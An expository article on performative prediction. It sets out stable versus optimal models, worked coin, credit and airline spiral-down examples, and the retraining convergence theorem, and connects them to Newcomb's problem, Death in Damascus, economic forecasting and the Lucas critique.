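# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning as Newcomb-like problems

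## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. The usual example is a bank's credit model, which estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate when the estimate is high, which makes the loan harder to repay, so some applicants default who would have repaid at a lower rate. When the bank later uses its repayment records to check the model or train a new one, those records already reflect the old model's effect on defaults.

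*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) used this case to introduce the formal framework that most later work in the field builds on. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Most sentences describe something, but saying "I apologize" performs the apology, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains.

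Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes and assumes that the source of the cases stays the same whichever model one fits. Under that assumption, the best model is the one with the lowest average error. If the model changes the data, "lowest error" becomes ambiguous, because one can measure error on the current data or on the data that each candidate model would produce. Since 1969, decision theorists have argued over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with much the same structure, in which a reward depends on a prediction of what the chooser will do.

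A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably return can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the better the hospital uses the forecast, the less accurate it appears in the records. Traffic forecasts also tend to make themselves wrong, because drivers crowd onto roads forecast to be clear.

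Feedback can change a model's inputs as well as the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two effects in the bank's case and consider the second harder to fix. First, the interest rate changes the default rate, which the bank could perhaps deal with by predicting default at a given interest rate. Second, applicants who learn how the score works may change their payment patterns to improve it, and then the old correlation between payment patterns and default no longer holds.

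### The formal setup

The parameters of a model, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. A single case is $z = (x, y)$, such as an applicant's financial features $x$ and the outcome $y$, and a loss function $\ell(z; \theta)$ gives the penalty for the model's error on that case. Perdomo and colleagues add the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, which gives, for each $\theta$, the distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that results when someone deploys the model with those parameters. For the bank, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the joint distribution of applicants' features and repayments under the interest rates that this model leads the bank to set.

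The map leaves out a good deal. It has no memory, so deploying the same model next year produces the same distribution as deploying it today. It also ignores every other reason why data drift, such as a recession. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey by two members of the original team, count this narrowness as a virtue, because it isolates the effect of deployment. To say how strong the effect is, Perdomo and colleagues call the map *ε-sensitive* if

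$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

for every pair of models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, that turns one distribution into the other. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ therefore bounds how far the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. If $\varepsilon = 0$ the data do not respond at all, and ordinary supervised learning returns.

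The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, once as the model under assessment and once as the cause of the data. It is useful to pull these roles apart. The *decoupled risk* is the expected loss of a model $\varphi$ on the data that a possibly different model $\theta$ produces:

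$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z; \varphi)].$$

The first slot holds the model in deployment and the second holds the model whose errors one counts, so $\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta)$.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}, \varphi).$$

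If a bank refits a stable model to the repayment records of the loans it priced with that model, it gets the same model back. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data the bank collects while using one give it no reason to change the model.

A model is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest of all models:

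$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta).$$

The bank would now evaluate each candidate model on the repayments that would follow if it priced loans with that candidate. The two definitions differ only in whether the first argument of the decoupled risk is held fixed during the minimization or varies with the second.

The optimal model minimizes performative risk over all models, including the stable one, so $\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})$. Neither property implies the other. Data from a model's own deployment is enough to test whether it is stable, but whether it is optimal also depends on the data that undeployed models would have produced.

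### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an example small enough to solve by hand. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. An outcome $Y$ is either 1 or 0, like a coin toss, and it is 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon \theta X.$$

The term $\mu X$ is the ordinary statistical signal, which makes the coin lean toward 1 when $X = +1$ and toward 0 when $X = -1$. The term $\varepsilon\theta X$ is the feedback. The forecaster announces the probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the coin leans further in the direction of the announcement. The loss is the squared difference between $Y$ and the forecast. The conditions $0 < \mu < \tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon < \tfrac12 - \mu$ keep the coin's probabilities between 0 and 1. The feedback coefficient is called $\varepsilon$ because, when it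 is positive, changing $\theta$ by some amount moves the distribution by exactly $\varepsilon$ times that amount in the earth mover's distance.

Suppose the forecaster has deployed $\theta$, and write $m = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$ for the coin's true lean. The expected squared loss of a forecast $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varphi X$ is the variance of the coin plus the square of the forecast's error. Because $X^2 = 1$, it comes out the same for both values of $X$:

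$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - m^2\right) + (m - \varphi)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2(\mu + \varepsilon\theta)\varphi + \varphi^2.$$

To find the stable model, hold $\theta$ fixed and minimize over $\varphi$. The variance does not depend on $\varphi$, so the best reply is the true lean, $\varphi = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. Stability requires this reply to be the model already in deployment, so $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$ and

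$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

To find the optimal model, set $\varphi = \theta$ before minimizing. The performative risk is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

The extra $\varepsilon$ in the denominator comes from the variance. A lopsided coin is easier to predict than a fair one, and a bolder forecast makes this coin more lopsided, so a forecast slightly bolder than the truth warrants lowers the loss. Lowering loss in this way, by moving the data toward a distribution that is easier to predict or more profitable, is called *steering*.

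Let $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$. A forecaster who ignores the feedback and fits a model to tosses made before there was any forecast arrives at $\theta = \mu = 0.2$. The stable value is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and the optimal value is $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.333$. The table gives the decoupled risk for every pairing of these values.

| Model in deployment | Loss of 0.2 | Loss of 0.25 | Loss of 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
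| 0.2 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| 0.25 | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| 0.333 | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

Each row holds the data fixed. In the row for 0.25, the model 0.25 has the lowest loss, and the derivation above shows that no value outside the table has a lower one. The performative risks are on the diagonal, and the optimal model has the lowest, 0.1833.

In the bottom row, a forecaster has deployed 0.333, and the data show that 0.25 would have done better, with a loss of 0.1792. That is accurate for the data in hand, but switching to 0.25 changes the data, so the forecaster ends up in the middle row with a loss of 0.1875, worse than before.

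### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. An agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains \$1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

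The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is either in the opaque box or not, and in both cases taking both yields \$1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so average more if the predictor is accurate enough. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, agents who take one box average \$990,000 and agents who take both average \$11,000. On these payoffs, one-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes and recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking one.

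Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that weaker predictors make Newcomb's problem feasible without any fantastic element, and that taking both boxes is right in those cases.

In *Death in Damascus*, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in the 1970s, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book was made up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if it lists the city he will be in. Deciding on either city is strong evidence that the appointment is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other.

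Richard Jeffrey, who devised the best-known form of evidential decision theory, proposed a test for such cases. A decision is *ratifiable* if it still looks best supposing one has made it, or "optimal if chosen" in the words of Skyrms (1990), *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In the Damascus story, neither choice of city is.

A deployed system can be in a position like these because the people around it learn how it generally behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars as its main case. In an experiment where a car picked a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning, and other drivers did not know which, careful days would probably look better, with fewer accidents for a little more travel time. But if a maker sold thousands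 of cars that always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this, cut in and refuse to give way. The careful policy would then be slower and less safe than the experiment suggested, because nobody in the experiment was responding to a policy. Bell and colleagues note existing reports of human drivers bullying timid automated cars.

They call an environment Newcomb-like when its outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions) as well as on the action it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent whose policy takes one box with probability $p$ earns $10p$ on average when it takes one box and $10p + 5$ when it takes both. Taking both is better by 5 at any fixed $p$, but the policy earns $5 + 5p$ on average, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

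In Bell and colleagues' version of the Damascus story, a policy of staying with probability $q$ earns $20q(1 - q)$, which is zero if the man is sure to stay or sure to flee and highest if he flips a fair coin. The coin flip is also ratifiable, since at $q = \tfrac12$ both cities are equally good. Both results assume a predictor who can foresee the policy but not the toss. Bell and colleagues think that assumption is realistic for software, whose source code may reveal the probabilities without revealing the draw.

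The coin table has the same shape as Newcomb's problem. Each row is a state of the world that corresponds to a policy already in force, and the model that does best within a row may not be the best one to deploy. But deploying a model causes the data that follow, as when the bank's model raises the default rate, whereas taking one box has no influence on a prediction already made.

### Stability, optimality and honesty

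Stability and optimality both rank models by loss. A model that issues probabilities can also be judged by whether its forecasts come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard. Let $p$ be a probability forecast and $f(p)$ the distribution of outcomes that results from announcing it. The forecast is a fixed point, and honest in the paper's sense, if $f(p) = p$.

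Their example is a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They suppose that announcing a probability $p$ produces a run with probability

$$p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p - \tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{9}{10}\right).$$

An announcement of 30 per cent is then wrong, because it makes the probability of a run about 25 per cent. Announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate. More than one forecast is therefore honest in this sense, and depositors will care a great deal which one the newspaper prints.

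A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which an honest report maximizes the expected score, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome is such a rule with the sign reversed. In the coin example without feedback, $\theta = \mu$ is therefore both the honest forecast and the one with the lowest expected loss.

With feedback, the standards lead to different forecasts. At $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = +1$, the forecaster who ignores the feedback announces 70 per cent, and the coin then lands on 1 with probability 74 per cent. The stable forecaster announces 75 per cent, which matches the resulting probability. The optimal forecaster announces 83.3 per cent, and the resulting probability is 76.7 per cent. This forecaster has the lowest average loss of the three.

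Here the stable forecast and the honest one are the same. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this always holds when the forecaster can report any probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report gets the highest expected score. It can fail when the model is more restricted. For example, a bank that had to give every applicant the same estimate would minimize squared loss by announcing the average default rate. That estimate could be stable under retraining and still be wrong for almost every applicant.

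## Earlier work in economics and stochastic optimization

Four decades before Nozick wrote about Newcomb's problem, economists were already arguing over whether a published forecast can come true. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that an economic forecast cannot come true. Many of his contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. His objection, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize it, was that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Predicting an eclipse does not change it, but Morgenstern thought that forecasters of social events always face this problem.

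One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can work this out too, and then Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. Holmes is in much the same position as the man in Damascus. Von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the example in their 1944 book on game theory, where the solution is for both men to randomize.

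### A forecast that survives its own publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon the same year in his work on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let $R(p)$ be the share the candidate gets if the pollster announces $p$. A correct public forecast is a number $p^*$ with $R(p^*) = p^*$. Such a forecast exists whenever $R$ is continuous. The gap $g(p) = R(p) - p$ is at least 0 at $p = 0$ and at most 0 at $p = 1$, so by continuity it equals 0 at some $p$ between 0 and 1, inclusive, and that $p$ is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument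 to several quantities at once.

Suppose, for example, that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that some voters respond to a poll by backing the underdog, so that $R(p) = 0.6 - 0.5(p - 0.5)$. Announcing the private forecast of 60 per cent lowers the result to 55 per cent, as Morgenstern would have expected. But if the pollster announces 56.7 per cent, the candidate gets 56.7 per cent.

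The continuity condition matters because every forecast may be far off if $R$ has large jumps. For example, if every driver takes a road when the forecast is for light traffic and avoids it when the forecast is for heavy traffic, neither kind of forecast will be accurate. Small jumps matter less. Votes come in whole numbers, so in practice $R$ moves in tiny steps, but some forecast is still right to within about one step.

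Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing $R$, including how much of the public will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If only half of the underdog voters in the example believed the poll, the correct announcement would be 58 per cent instead of 56.7. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no method for finding it, and he supplies one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

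Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes the assumption that the forecaster knows how much people believe its forecasts, and lets people revise their expectations after each error. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was available. In that case the announcement itself brings about the outcome, so its accuracy is little evidence of the forecaster's insight.

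### Rational expectations and the Lucas critique

John Muth's hypothesis of rational expectations, which he published in 1961, put the fixed point inside the economy. He wanted to explain farm prices. Farmers decide how much to plant on the basis of the price they expect, and a high expected price leads them to plant more, which lowers the actual price. Suppose

$$\text{price} = 18 - 0.8 \times \text{expected price}.$$

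If farmers always expect last year's price and last year's price was 12, prices run 8.4, 11.3, 9.0 and so on, and the farmers are wrong every year. Muth proposed that people's expectations match, on average, what the relevant economic theory predicts. Here 10 is the only price that results when farmers expect it, so under Muth's proposal they expect 10 and get it, apart from the effects of weather and other chance events.

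Muth argued that public predictions of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani studied would have no substantial effect unless they rested on inside information, because people already expect what the forecaster would announce. Some economists hoped that this disposed of the problem, but the argument depends heavily on that assumption about people's expectations. Palacio-Vera reports that Rothschild found in 1964, using a model of the same farm-price cycle, that under suitable conditions a perfect public forecast lets the price settle through shrinking swings, but with an imperfect forecast the market never reaches equilibrium.

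Rational expectations also describe an equilibrium, which need not be optimal. Depositors in the newspaper example could all correctly expect a low risk of a bank run or all correctly expect a high one, and the rational expectations condition does not favour the low one.

In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized the way economists used past records to estimate the effects of taxes or the money supply and advise on new policies. He argued that a new policy would change the expectations people had formed under the old one, and with them the relationships the economists had estimated.

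A standard illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

$$\text{unemployment} = 6 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}),$$

in percentage points, and that under the old policy inflation moved around an average of 2 per cent, which is what everyone expected. An economist who fits a line to those years gets $7 - 0.5 \times \text{inflation}$. According to this line, inflation of 6 per cent should bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. If the government then holds inflation at 6 per cent, people come to expect 6, and unemployment returns to 6.

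Like the experiment with randomly careful cars, the fitted line was accurate about surprises. A single year of unexpected inflation would have lowered unemployment. The mistake is to judge a lasting policy by data that a different policy produced. In the notation of the previous section, the economist computes $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$, where $\theta$ is the old policy and $\varphi$ the new one, but the government will get $\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi, \varphi)$. The Minneapolis Fed made a similar argument to elected officials and the public in *Rational Expectations*, an essay on why traditional views of how economic policy works are wrong.

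### Optimizing when the decision changes the odds

Engineers and operations researchers came to the problem from the other side, as people who wanted the best decision and were willing to write down its effects. In a stochastic program, a planner chooses $x$ before learning some uncertain quantity $\omega$, and minimizes the expected cost. The usual assumption is that the distribution of $\omega$ does not depend on $x$. From the 1990s on, and notably in a 1998 paper by Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff, researchers worked out methods for cases in which it does, under the names *endogenous* or *decision-dependent* uncertainty. Dupačová (2006), in *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty*, writes the problem as minimizing

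$$F(x) = \int f(x, \omega)\, P_x(d\omega).$$

If we write $\theta$ for $x$, $z$ for $\omega$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for $P_x$, this is the performative risk. A planner who minimizes it is looking for what machine learning, fourteen years later, named the performative optimum.

If the planner knows how $P_x$ depends on $x$, it is sometimes possible to remove the dependence. Suppose every $P_x$ has a density $p(x, \omega)$ with respect to one fixed distribution $Q$. Then

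$$F(x) = \int f(x, \omega)\, p(x, \omega)\, Q(d\omega),$$

which is an ordinary stochastic program with a new cost, $f \cdot p$. This "push-in" technique has a price, because the new cost may lack the convenient shape of the old one. Imagine a household that chooses how much of any accident bill to pay itself, $x$, between 0 and 1, and suppose its chance of an accident is $1 - x$ because it takes more care when it has more to lose. With or without an accident, its cost is a straight line in $x$. Its expected cost, ignoring the insurance premium, is $x(1 - x)$, which is lowest at both ends and highest in the middle. Going downhill from a starting point no longer guarantees the best answer in problems of this shape.

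Dupačová identifies two cases that remain manageable. In the first, the distribution has a known form and the decision only sets its parameters. For example, a manager with a limited budget chooses how fast each station in a queue works, simulates customers at those speeds, and adjusts the speeds step by step. In the second, the decision selects one distribution from a finite list. For example, a planner decides which roads to reinforce against disasters, and each road is more likely to survive if reinforced. The planner can in principle solve the problem for every combination of roads and keep the best. Branch-and-bound methods shorten the search by discarding groups of combinations that cannot contain the best one.

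Other decisions affect when the planner learns something, but not the probabilities. An oil company does not know how much a field holds until it drills, and drilling does not alter the amount in the ground. Goel and Grossmann (2006) study problems of this type in *A Class of stochastic programs with decision dependent uncertainty*. These problems are difficult because of a rule that every such model needs: the company's plans for two scenarios must be the same until it can tell them apart. Ordinarily the modeller knows in advance when the rule stops applying. Here that depends on when the company drills, so the model has to tie the rule to yes-or-no variables for drilling each field in each year, and the number of these conditions grows quickly.

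Solvers have continued to improve. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) adapts a standard method for two-stage problems. In tests on three production-planning problems, the adapted method was very effective on large instances.

One decision can have both effects. A shop that runs out of stock does not see how many more customers would have bought, and Dupačová notes that it may therefore be worth ordering more than usual to learn about demand. If the shop does not notice that its sales records depend on its orders, it can make very poor ordering decisions.

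### How an airline can forecast its way to lower revenue

Airlines sell the same seats at different fares and hold some back for passengers who will pay more. The number held back is the *protection level*, $s$. Let the high fare be 1 and the low fare 0.7. Holding back one more seat is worthwhile if the chance that high-fare demand exceeds $s$ is greater than 0.7, since the airline gives up a sure 0.7 for a chance at 1. The airline should therefore set $s$ at the 30th percentile of high-fare demand. This is Littlewood's rule, which is correct when high-fare demand does not depend on $s$.

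But some customers would pay the high fare but buy the low one when it is available. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when the airline ignores this. To see the mechanism in an extreme case, suppose that a plane has 100 seats, every customer is flexible in this way, about 100 customers want a seat on each flight, and on 70 per cent of flights at least 95 do.

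1. The airline starts by protecting 95 seats. Five customers buy low-fare tickets, and the rest have to pay the high fare.
2. The airline's records now show high-fare demand of at least 90 on 70 per cent of flights, so the rule gives a protection level of 90.
3. Ten customers buy low-fare tickets on later flights. The records show high-fare demand of at least 85 on 70 per cent of flights, and the rule gives 85.

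The protection level falls by five at each revision until the airline protects no seats at all. Everyone then pays 0.7, although they would have paid 1. The airline sees no reason in its records to protect seats again, because high-fare customers now appear there only when the cheap seats have sold out, which happens too rarely to justify holding a seat.

This is the gap between stability and optimality in a commercial setting. Let $X_s$ be the high-fare demand that the airline records when it protects $s$ seats. From those records, it estimates that protecting $t$ seats would earn

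$$0.7\,(100 - t) + \mathbb{E}[\min(t, X_s)].$$

Littlewood's rule maximizes expected revenue over $t$ with $s$ held fixed, and applying it many times is repeated retraining. A protection level of zero is performatively stable, but an airline that accounted for the effect of $s$ on its customers would protect all 100 seats.

The same three researchers had given a less extreme example in a conference paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), also titled *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. They simulated a 100-seat flight with the same two fares. About 50 customers who want only low-fare tickets arrive first, then about 50 flexible customers, then about 50 who want only high-fare tickets. The revenue manager's model leaves out the flexible customers and assumes about 75 customers in each of the other groups. It gives a protection level of 70, when the best level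 is 95. Keeping the level at 70 would have lost only a limited amount of revenue. But when the manager started from 100 and kept updating the level with recorded high-fare sales, it spiralled down to the worst possible value in all ten simulated runs, so refining the wrong model with data led to worse decisions than leaving it alone would have.

Some of the harm in this simulation comes from recording sales instead of demand. With 70 seats protected, the airline can hardly sell more than 70 high-fare tickets, however many people want them, so the manager cannot tell from the records that 70 is too low. If the manager had also counted the customers the airline turned away, the records would have shown about 100 high-fare customers, and Littlewood's rule would have given 95. But when every customer is flexible, the protection level falls even though the airline counts everyone, and Kleywegt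 and colleagues find that spiralling can occur with either sort of data.

### What performative prediction added

In stochastic programming the planner usually starts with a formula for $P_x$, whereas in performative prediction the learner doesn't know the distribution map and can only deploy a model and observe the resulting data. The airline's manager was in the same position, but did not know that there was a map to learn. Perdomo and colleagues asked what a learner who doesn't know the map can achieve by retraining, and under what conditions retraining converges.

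Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to a change in the models. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster announces a number that exactly determines the outcome, so a forecast that comes true has no error and no other forecast can beat it. Machine-learning models usually cannot predict perfectly, even when their predictions are not published. When some error is unavoidable, because the outcome is partly random (as in the coin example) or the model is too simple, one model can be the best for the data that its own deployment produces, while another would have a lower loss on the data that its deployment produces.

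The older theory also dealt with one central forecast about a whole market or electorate. Performative prediction involves many individual predictions, such as a credit score for each applicant, and these can change people's features as well as their outcomes, so accuracy is a stricter requirement. In Perdomo's terms, the 1954 papers required only that the average prediction equal the average outcome, which a bank could achieve by giving every applicant the same estimate. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon also needed the aggregate outcome to respond continuously to one number. Perdomo and colleagues instead place their condition, the sensitivity bound $\varepsilon$, on the whole distribution of people's features and outcomes.

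## The case for retraining until the model is stable

Organizations that run predictive models usually retrain them when the data drift, whatever the cause. A bank that sees more defaults than its model predicted fits a new model to its latest records, and if the new model changes who defaults, the bank soon has to refit. Perdomo and colleagues proposed treating this cycle, which practitioners tend to regard as a nuisance, as a search for an equilibrium. If the successive models settle on one, that model is performatively stable, and the bank can stop retraining. Hardt (2026) also points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining is always available as a way to cope. The bank only has to collect data under its current model and doesn't need to know the distribution map.

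Supporters of stability also argue that a stable model accurately fits the outcomes that arise when the bank acts on the model's predictions, whereas an ordinary model fits past outcomes, which arose under some other model. If a stable model is flexible enough and gives a group of applicants a 10 per cent chance of default, about 10 per cent of them default at the interest rate the bank sets based on that estimate, which is what a loan officer would take the estimate to mean.

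A third argument is that the bank can check stability from current data alone. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the bank collects data under the deployed model, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, and sees whether the deployed one does as well. In the coin example, a forecaster who uses the stable value, 0.25, can confirm it by tossing the coin many times. A forecaster who uses the optimal value, 0.333, cannot confirm it this way, because the value that best fits the tosses will be about 0.267 however many there are. Only data from other forecasts could show that 0.333 is better. For a bank, getting such data means lending to real people at rates set by models it may not want to use.

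All this matters only if retraining does settle down.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does when the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

They require the loss to be *γ-strongly convex* in the parameters. For any case $z$ and any two models,

$$\ell(z; \theta') \ge \ell(z; \theta) + \nabla \ell(z; \theta)^{\top}(\theta' - \theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2,$$

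where the gradient $\nabla\ell$ collects the slopes of the loss in each parameter. In plain words, the graph of the loss is a bowl that curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$. It has a single lowest point, and the slope grows by at least $\gamma$ for every unit of distance from that point. If new data tilt the bowl slightly, the lowest point therefore moves only slightly. In a flat-bottomed bowl, a slight tilt could move it from one side to the other.

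The loss must also be *β-smooth* in the data:

$$\lVert \nabla \ell(z; \theta) - \nabla \ell(z'; \theta) \rVert \le \beta \lVert z - z' \rVert.$$

When a case changes by one unit, for example because an applicant opens another credit line, its contribution to the slope changes by at most $\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues assume a similar bound for changes in the parameters, but their proof of this theorem doesn't use it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave it out.

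The last condition is that the distribution map is ε-sensitive with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Then repeated risk minimization, in which each new model $\theta_{k+1}$ minimizes $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_k, \varphi)$ over $\varphi$, converges to a unique stable model, and

$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \rVert.$$

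Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.2 and the first model is 0.25 away, four rounds are enough to come within 0.001. At a ratio of 0.9, the bound guarantees this only after 53 rounds.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the ratio is 1 or more, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples showing that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The bank can't lower the ratio by changing units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) note in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling the scale of the parameters halves both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma/\beta$, so the ratio stays the same.

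### Why the distance shrinks

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that best fits the data produced by deploying $\theta$. The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and their best fits, $a = G(\theta)$ and $b = G(\theta')$.

1. On the data from $\theta'$, the model $b$ has the lowest loss, so the slope of the expected loss at $b$ is zero. (If $b$ is at the edge of the allowed range, a similar inequality does the same work.)
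2. On the data from $\theta$, the lowest point is $a$. By strong convexity, the slope at $b$ in the direction away from $a$ is at least $\gamma\lVert a - b\rVert$.
3. Replacing the data from $\theta'$ with the data from $\theta$ therefore changes the slope at $b$ by at least $\gamma\lVert a - b\rVert$.
4. But the two distributions are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$ apart in earth mover's distance, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most $\beta$. The slope at $b$ can therefore change by at most $\varepsilon\beta\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$.
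5. Putting the two bounds together gives $\gamma\lVert a - b\rVert \le \varepsilon\beta\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$.

Dividing by $\gamma$ shows that the distance between the best fits is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the distance between the deployed models. This factor is less than 1. Applied to successive models in the retraining sequence, the bound shows that each change is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the one before, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a model that refitting returns unchanged. There can't be two such models, because retraining would leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. Applying the bound $k$ times to the distance from the stable model gives the rate in the theorem.

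This proof that a stable model exists also gives a procedure for finding one, which Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity argument does not. Each round of retraining must find the best available model for the current data, but no model has to predict perfectly.

In the coin example, the squared loss has curvature $\gamma = 2$, and changing a toss from 0 to 1 changes the slope by 2, so $\beta = 2$. The ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is therefore $\varepsilon$. Let $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, and let the forecaster begin by announcing 50 per cent in every case ($\theta = 0$).

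| Round | Model $\theta$ | Forecast when $X = +1$ | Resulting probability | Distance from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.002 |

Each forecast equals the probability that the previous forecast produced, and the distance to the stable forecast falls to a fifth in every round, which is the rate the theorem guarantees. The second refit illustrates the proof. Deploying 0.2 instead of 0 moves the data by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, which changes the slope of the loss at 0.2 by $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. The slope rises by 2 per unit of the forecast, so the minimum moves by 0.04, from 0.2 to 0.24.

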